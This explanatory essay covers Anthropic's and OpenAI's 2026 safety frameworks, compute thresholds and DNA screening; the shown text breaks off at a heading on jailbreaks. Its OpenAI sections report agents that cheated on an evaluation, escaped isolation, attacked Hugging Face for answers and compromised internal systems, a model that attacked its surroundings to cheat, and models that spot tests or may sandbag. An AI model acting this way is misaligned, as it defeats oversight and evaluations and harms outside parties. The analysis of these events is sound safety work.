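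Governments had also been slow. Anthropic wrote that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without government help. Anthropic's example was SL5, the research institute RAND's highest security level, which is meant to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

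Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than keep its old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It said loose definitions would defeat the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 lists the measures Anthropic intends to take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

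### Biology tests and a trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are Anthropic's main example of the zone of ambiguity. By February 2026, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer make a strong argument that a given model posed little risk. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A model may correctly answer written questions about laboratory work and still be of little use to someone who has no laboratory experience and can't tell what went wrong when an experiment fails.

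A laboratory trial can measure this directly. Anthropic had supported one, probably the study Hong and colleagues published that month as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, they had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

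The AI models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). On individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

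The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant result less than a third of the time. The trial also tested novices, so it does not measure how much AI helps a trained biologist.

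The result was also out of date almost as soon as it appeared. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, much as vendors released new versions of their products before the Orange Book's evaluators had finished with the old ones. A developer can repeat the trial for each new model, but if trials take this long, it will always be judging a model on evidence about an older one. Quick tests avoid the delay, but models had already passed most of them.

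### Models that recognise tests

Even a timely and difficult test can mislead if the model behaves differently during it. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

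A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it, but there is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its September 2025 report on the model's testing, Anthropic described suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them.

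Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A model can't pass a hard programming test by realising that it is a test, but it could deliberately do badly and look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both possibilities among the limits of its analysis: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

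Outside testers have also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said it would need harder ones to establish an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success.

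When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This information was probably better evidence than more tests would have been, because a company knows far more about its models than an outsider can learn in ten working days. But relying on it made the assessment less independent, because METR had to trust what Anthropic chose to share.

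### The threshold for AI research

By early 2026 Anthropic's threshold for AI research had become as ambiguous as the one for biology. Version 2.1 of the policy had set the threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at the company. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one based on the speed of progress.

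*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current rule, under which a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

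Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. AI speeds up the first much more than the second.
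2. Suppose that better methods used to provide two-thirds of the progress. To double the total, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, because (2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2. If they provided only half, they must improve three times as fast.
3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and progress depends on the square root of each, then progress that is two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.
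4. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the figure today may be nearer ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about 12 times, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, and the calculation depends on a very simple model of research, as Cotra acknowledges. It is more useful for explaining the threshold than for deciding whether Anthropic has met it.

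METR had already found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

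Anthropic then gave METR much more access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably caused most of the increase.

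Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a rival could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. METR also says much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

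### The August report and the November filing

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than two, but its private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a better description.

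METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because it made a close result sound clear. A precise threshold also helps little when the measurement is imprecise. METR's later estimate could be wrong by half in either direction, which is far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

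Anthropic's position then changed quickly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, judging by how fast it was advancing overall and what it expected of future models, not by anything it had seen current models do. The last two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

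Cotra argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress. She may be right, but the exact date matters less under a rule that also counts expected progress. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. NIST acted early against SHA-1 on the same principle, but NIST had a published attack that anyone could check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

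It is also unclear what the announcement requires Anthropic to do, whereas under the 2023 design, crossing a threshold was supposed to trigger a fixed set of safeguards. The company says it is still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development in one place, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its safeguards more thoroughly internally. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

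### Repair or broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, defends version 3 as correcting a mistake. In his view, the old commitments tied the company to safeguards specified years in advance, with little idea of what later models would be like, and gave its staff a reason to interpret unclear results as a pass. He also argues that a company that stopped on its own might achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, partly agrees. It sees value in the new reports and in a policy that is more realistic about what one company will do, but has reservations about the weaker commitments.

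Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI companies closely, regards the change as a broken promise. Anthropic gained trust from its commitments, and people took jobs there or supported it partly because of them. It then dropped the most important one as its models were getting close to the point where that commitment might have mattered. That makes its remaining promises less credible, including the ones in version 3.

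The old promise always had conditions. Earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic said so publicly. Anthropic had also always described the policy as one it would revise. But an exception for a particular situation is narrower than a general decision not to be bound, and many readers had understandably expected Anthropic to keep the promise.

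The case for repair is strongest on the thresholds. The biology trial and the dispute over the 1.97 figure suggest that Anthropic was right to call them ambiguous, and METR's tests had similar problems. The case is weaker on dropping the commitment to stop. Tests that can't rule out danger are a reason to set lower thresholds or leave a wider margin, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic's better argument for dropping the commitment is about competition, which has little to do with the quality of the tests.

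Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still choose to hold back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. This is some evidence that a company may slow down even without a binding promise. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, where they could speed up its research.

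Anthropic seems to recognise this gap. In its October roadmap, the company says that policies on dangerous releases may need an addition on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposes laws that would require audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

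## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: safeguards tied mainly to release

Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. The weakness in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, was that most of its safeguards began at release, on the assumption that a model does harm mainly once outsiders can use it. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

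### The scorecard of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including cybersecurity, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Each model got one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. If that rating was high, OpenAI could still make the model more capable inside the company, but it had to stop development if the rating was critical.

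Inside the company, the main protection was security against theft. The policy's one sentence on misalignment required dependable evidence that a critical-risk model would not start critical-risk tasks without instructions. AI Lab Watch's critical 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says OpenAI never explained how it would get this evidence or how much would be enough.

The second rating also had a flaw. A model that knew how to make a dangerous pathogen but refused direct requests would get a reassuring rating, even if a persistent user could extract the answer by rewording the question.

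### High and Critical in the April 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

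In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and work out how to exploit them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models need them during development too. The details differ by area:

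| Area | High: before release | High: inside the company | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | No further safeguards | Security controls | The same |

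An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The framework mostly deferred decisions about Critical capabilities, and AI Lab Watch pointed out that the responses to them were still unspecified. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. The High standard was also vague. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI did not define how sure it had to be that they did.

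### Dangers inside the company

The 2025 version addressed internal risk better than the previous version. It covered major AI agents that OpenAI used only internally, and it treated both misaligned models and malicious users as possible causes of harm. But only High cyber ability clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model rated High in AI research needed only security controls, although it would probably work with the company's own code and computers every day. AI Lab Watch wanted internal use of models rated High in AI research to also trigger the misalignment safeguards.

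The framework protected evaluations even less. OpenAI's testers were supposed to measure what an attacker could get from a model by using a version that almost never refused, with the best tools available. This is a sound way to measure ability, but the model may be at its most dangerous during the test. A test does not clearly count as a "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework's main text had no separate rule for containing a model during testing.

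The timing of the tests was another gap. OpenAI normally tested models before deployment, and tested them earlier only if its forecasts suggested they could pose a severe risk during development. So if the company underestimated a model, it would see no reason to test it early.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where a model might get around oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that this policy omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking this policy, but its strongest promise about internal risk is in the earlier one, which has less legal force.

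### Warnings before July 2026

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, because thieves may steal them, staff may misuse them, or the models may act on aims nobody intended. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a report on internal deployment that April. OpenAI also warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass its containment and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

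OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, a day before it disclosed a much more serious failure.

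The first signs of that failure appeared two months earlier. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another team, following up an automated security alert, linked similar activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff who responded advised that stopping the activity "was not required". An outage led to a security investigation on 5 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

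These signs are easier to connect in hindsight, because different teams saw different parts of the activity. But unlike METR's theoretical warnings, they were observations of models doing what the isolation was supposed to prevent. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first one and the attack.

### Hugging Face and Astra

On 11 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents had been working together to cheat on the evaluation, and around 700 attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. Nobody had instructed them to target the company. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

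OpenAI was not monitoring the evaluation. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

As in Operation Aurora, the harm began on the trusted side, in this case in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but if it is correct, OpenAI already had a working defence and had not applied it to its own tests.

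Outsiders know less about the causes than one might assume from the numbers. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and gave them six days to investigate. They had so much material that they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and that model had itself been involved in the events. They could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May.

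The second event came from OpenAI's ordinary testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from recent flaws. It also had experts assess the model, and in their assessments Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

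### The pauses and their cost

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in 2026. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Internal access to the long-running model | Unwanted actions that tests had missed |
| After the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | To make them secure |
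| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | To strengthen isolation and extend monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To set higher safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

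Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause announced in August as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously publicly slowed a model over its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power spent on running a model. A run that needs 100 units would need about 20 more for the monitors, or a sixth of the new total (20/120). Constantin's "a fifth of the machine" is therefore slightly too high, and the share applies only to monitored work. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools,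 if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.

The August version of the system was also slow. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The process could take an hour, while human criminals need on average about half that time to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike.

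OpenAI had also trained Astra to behave better. In one experiment, testers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models can often tell when they are being tested, and finding no attempts doesn't rule out rare ones. If there were 300 tests, a true rate of up to about 1% would still be plausible (3/300, at the 95% confidence level). An agent that fails once in a hundred hard tasks would fail often in a large training run.

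### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not updated the framework when it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, or when it announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI can reply that it did specify the safeguards in its August and September posts, and that it judged them sufficient. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising measures it should have written down beforehand. The framework is too loosely worded to settle this, because it does not require the Critical standard to appear in any particular document, and OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the text first. Still, a standard restrains a company less if, in the same weeks, the company writes it and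 applies it to a model it wants to release.

### Safety cases and the promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework to cover training as well as deployment. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The April 2025 text is now more than 19 months old, although OpenAI promised to review it at least yearly. It is also somewhat unclear who is responsible for the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

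OpenAI has published parts of a replacement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out draft guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot cause severe harm outside the company. Supporting claims could be that the model has no route to the internet and that staff can stop it in time if it finds one. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of attempts to break the isolation.

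To write a safety case, a team starts from the harm and works out what would prevent it, so it has to defend its assumptions before the run begins. In July, a safety case might have exposed the belief that the model was too weak to need monitoring. However, a developer that writes and approves its own safety case can still convince itself that its assumptions are sound. OpenAI wants structured documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to make these practices official.

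OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. Advanced training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the isolation. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is far quicker than the August procedure, but the total delay still depends on how soon OpenAI notices a problem.

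Outside scrutiny has also grown. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should give them a better view than six days did, although OpenAI still takes part voluntarily.

### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addressed part of this gap earlier. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities. At OpenAI, a model rated High in that area needed only security controls.

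Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has also addressed models that might deceive their developers. It proposes automated monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model can reason well enough to undermine human control. The company was still researching how to handle models that could evade that monitoring. Its rule for internal use also depends on the term "large-scale", so it is unclear whether the rule would have covered an evaluation like the one at OpenAI.

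### Adaptation or reaction to an incident

OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports a softer version, that they were not simply a reaction to the breach. Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. It had already paused the long-running model because of failures it found itself, and it restricted Astra because of a test result, as the framework intended. OpenAI announced the rewrite 38 days after the attack, despite the computing power and research delays involved, which was far faster than governments changed their rules on passwords or zero trust.

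The stricter isolation and wider monitoring are harder to separate from the attack. In its September account, OpenAI ties the two-week pause to the incident, and the company had known since at least April 2025 why a model that escaped its controls would be dangerous. About 18 months passed between METR's argument and the attack, and OpenAI's own staff saw the problem during the last six weeks of that period. OpenAI probably would have extended its monitoring eventually, but not that summer.

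OpenAI's practice has also changed faster than its rules. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, it had temporary controls, comparable to the cockpit bars the FAA first allowed, but no equivalent of the permanent standard that followed within four months of 11 September. A company may reasonably want to try new controls before writing them into a policy, especially as the models keep changing. In the meantime, outsiders can judge OpenAI's conduct only against its blog posts.

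The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI learned something. In June, its staff found models reaching the internet and let the evaluation continue. When a research model gained limited internet access in September despite the stronger isolation, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

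## Compute limits, DNA sequence lists and jailbreak patches as proxies for danger

Anthropic and OpenAI test what their models can do, but several other AI-related safeguards rely on a proxy, such as how much computing a developer spent on a model or how closely a customer's DNA order resembles a known toxin. These safeguards work somewhat like antivirus signatures, which identify a threat by a known feature, and they fail when something dangerous lacks that feature.

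### What 10^25 and 10^26 operations mean

Some laws use the number of multiplications and additions needed to train an AI model to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. A typical AI chip of 2023 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold in about three days and the state laws' threshold in about a month.

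The EU's compute threshold is also more flexible than California's. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. In California, a model at or below 10^26 operations doesn't count as a frontier model.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate which side of the line it falls on. The usual formula is

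operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

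6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of the American one. To reach 10^26 operations with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can seldom do this calculation because most leading companies keep the figures secret. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best model in early 2025, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's correction reporting this.

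### How capability came loose from compute

When EU officials drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of a model's training compute went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. More pretraining reliably produced a more capable model, so compute was a reasonable proxy, according to a 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The essay describes several ways the link between compute and capability has since weakened.

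Developers now do more training after pretraining. In reasoning training, a model practises on difficult problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model probably built on it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, which uses compute that training thresholds don't include.

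SB 53 counts training after pretraining, but it gives every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and a tenth as many for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold, even if the reasoning training produced most of the model's ability to solve hard problems.

Models can also be trained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's training compute, so a student can fall well below the compute limit even when its teacher is far above it. Developers can also have one model write training text for another, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's GPT-4o for phi-4. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4.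 The EU counts compute used to generate training text, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability even if the stages of training stay the same, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI calls this software efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover it.

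In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that new laws around the world largely assumed that capability came from ever larger pretraining. He was right that companies were turning to reasoning methods. His suggestion that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" looks less accurate now, since pretraining has improved rapidly in 2026.

### Claude models below the line

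The best evidence that the American line is too high came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, some with considerably less. These included models that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

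McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, which would be a serious failure if true. But the models in that attack were OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'. If efficiency tripled every year, as in the example above, this tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

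The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements, many of which would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be. A commenter replied that McCandlish's statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may still have used more than 10^26.

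### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds still have advantages. A developer decides roughly how much computing to use before training starts, so a regulator can know in advance which models to examine. Auditors can check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model and often gives an ambiguous result. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. It sees the threshold as a way to choose models for closer examination, and suggests combining it with tests or with rules for whole companies. SB 53 already partly does this by making its strictest duties depend on a company's revenue as well.

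This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for setting it at 10^26. A first filter can safely flag harmless models, since closer examination will clear them, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody examines the models it lets through. The EU's threshold suits this purpose better because it is lower and the EU can also designate models below it.

### Screening DNA orders

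Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If part of an order closely resembles an entry on the list, staff ask what the customer wants the DNA for, and may refuse the order. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders, and an executive order in May 2025 called for that policy to be revised or replaced.

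Screening DNA against a list of known sequences assumes that a harmful protein will resemble one already on the list. This was reasonable while most engineered proteins were close copies of natural ones, but AI tools can now design proteins that may do the same job with a rather different sequence.

A team led by Microsoft researchers, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, measured the problem in a study in *Science* in October 2025. Working only on computers, they used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins and tested whether four screening programs flagged the new versions. Results varied widely, and one program missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned sequences. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix, as security researchers do with a software flaw. After the fix, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to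 still work.

These two figures exaggerate the improvement, because the first is for one poor performer and the second is an average for the most worrying designs. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. The result is still encouraging because the industry fixed a serious gap before any known attack used it. The fix mostly made the software better at recognising distant relatives of listed proteins, so a dangerous protein unlike anything on the list could still get through. Looser matching also risks more false alarms, as it did for antivirus software.

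*Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that biosecurity needs the kind of change that network security went through, and that static lists cannot deal with new pathogens that AI might help people design. It proposes secure tracking of biological designs, deliberate attempts to break the defences, and shared information about threats. Like zero trust, this approach would assume that some attacks get past the first barrier.

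That assumption fits biology less well than computing. A company can cut an intruder off from its network and restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. Screening before delivery therefore has to remain a strong barrier, even if it is no longer the only one. Tracking designs might also reveal a dangerous project before anyone orders the DNA.

### Patching jailbreaks

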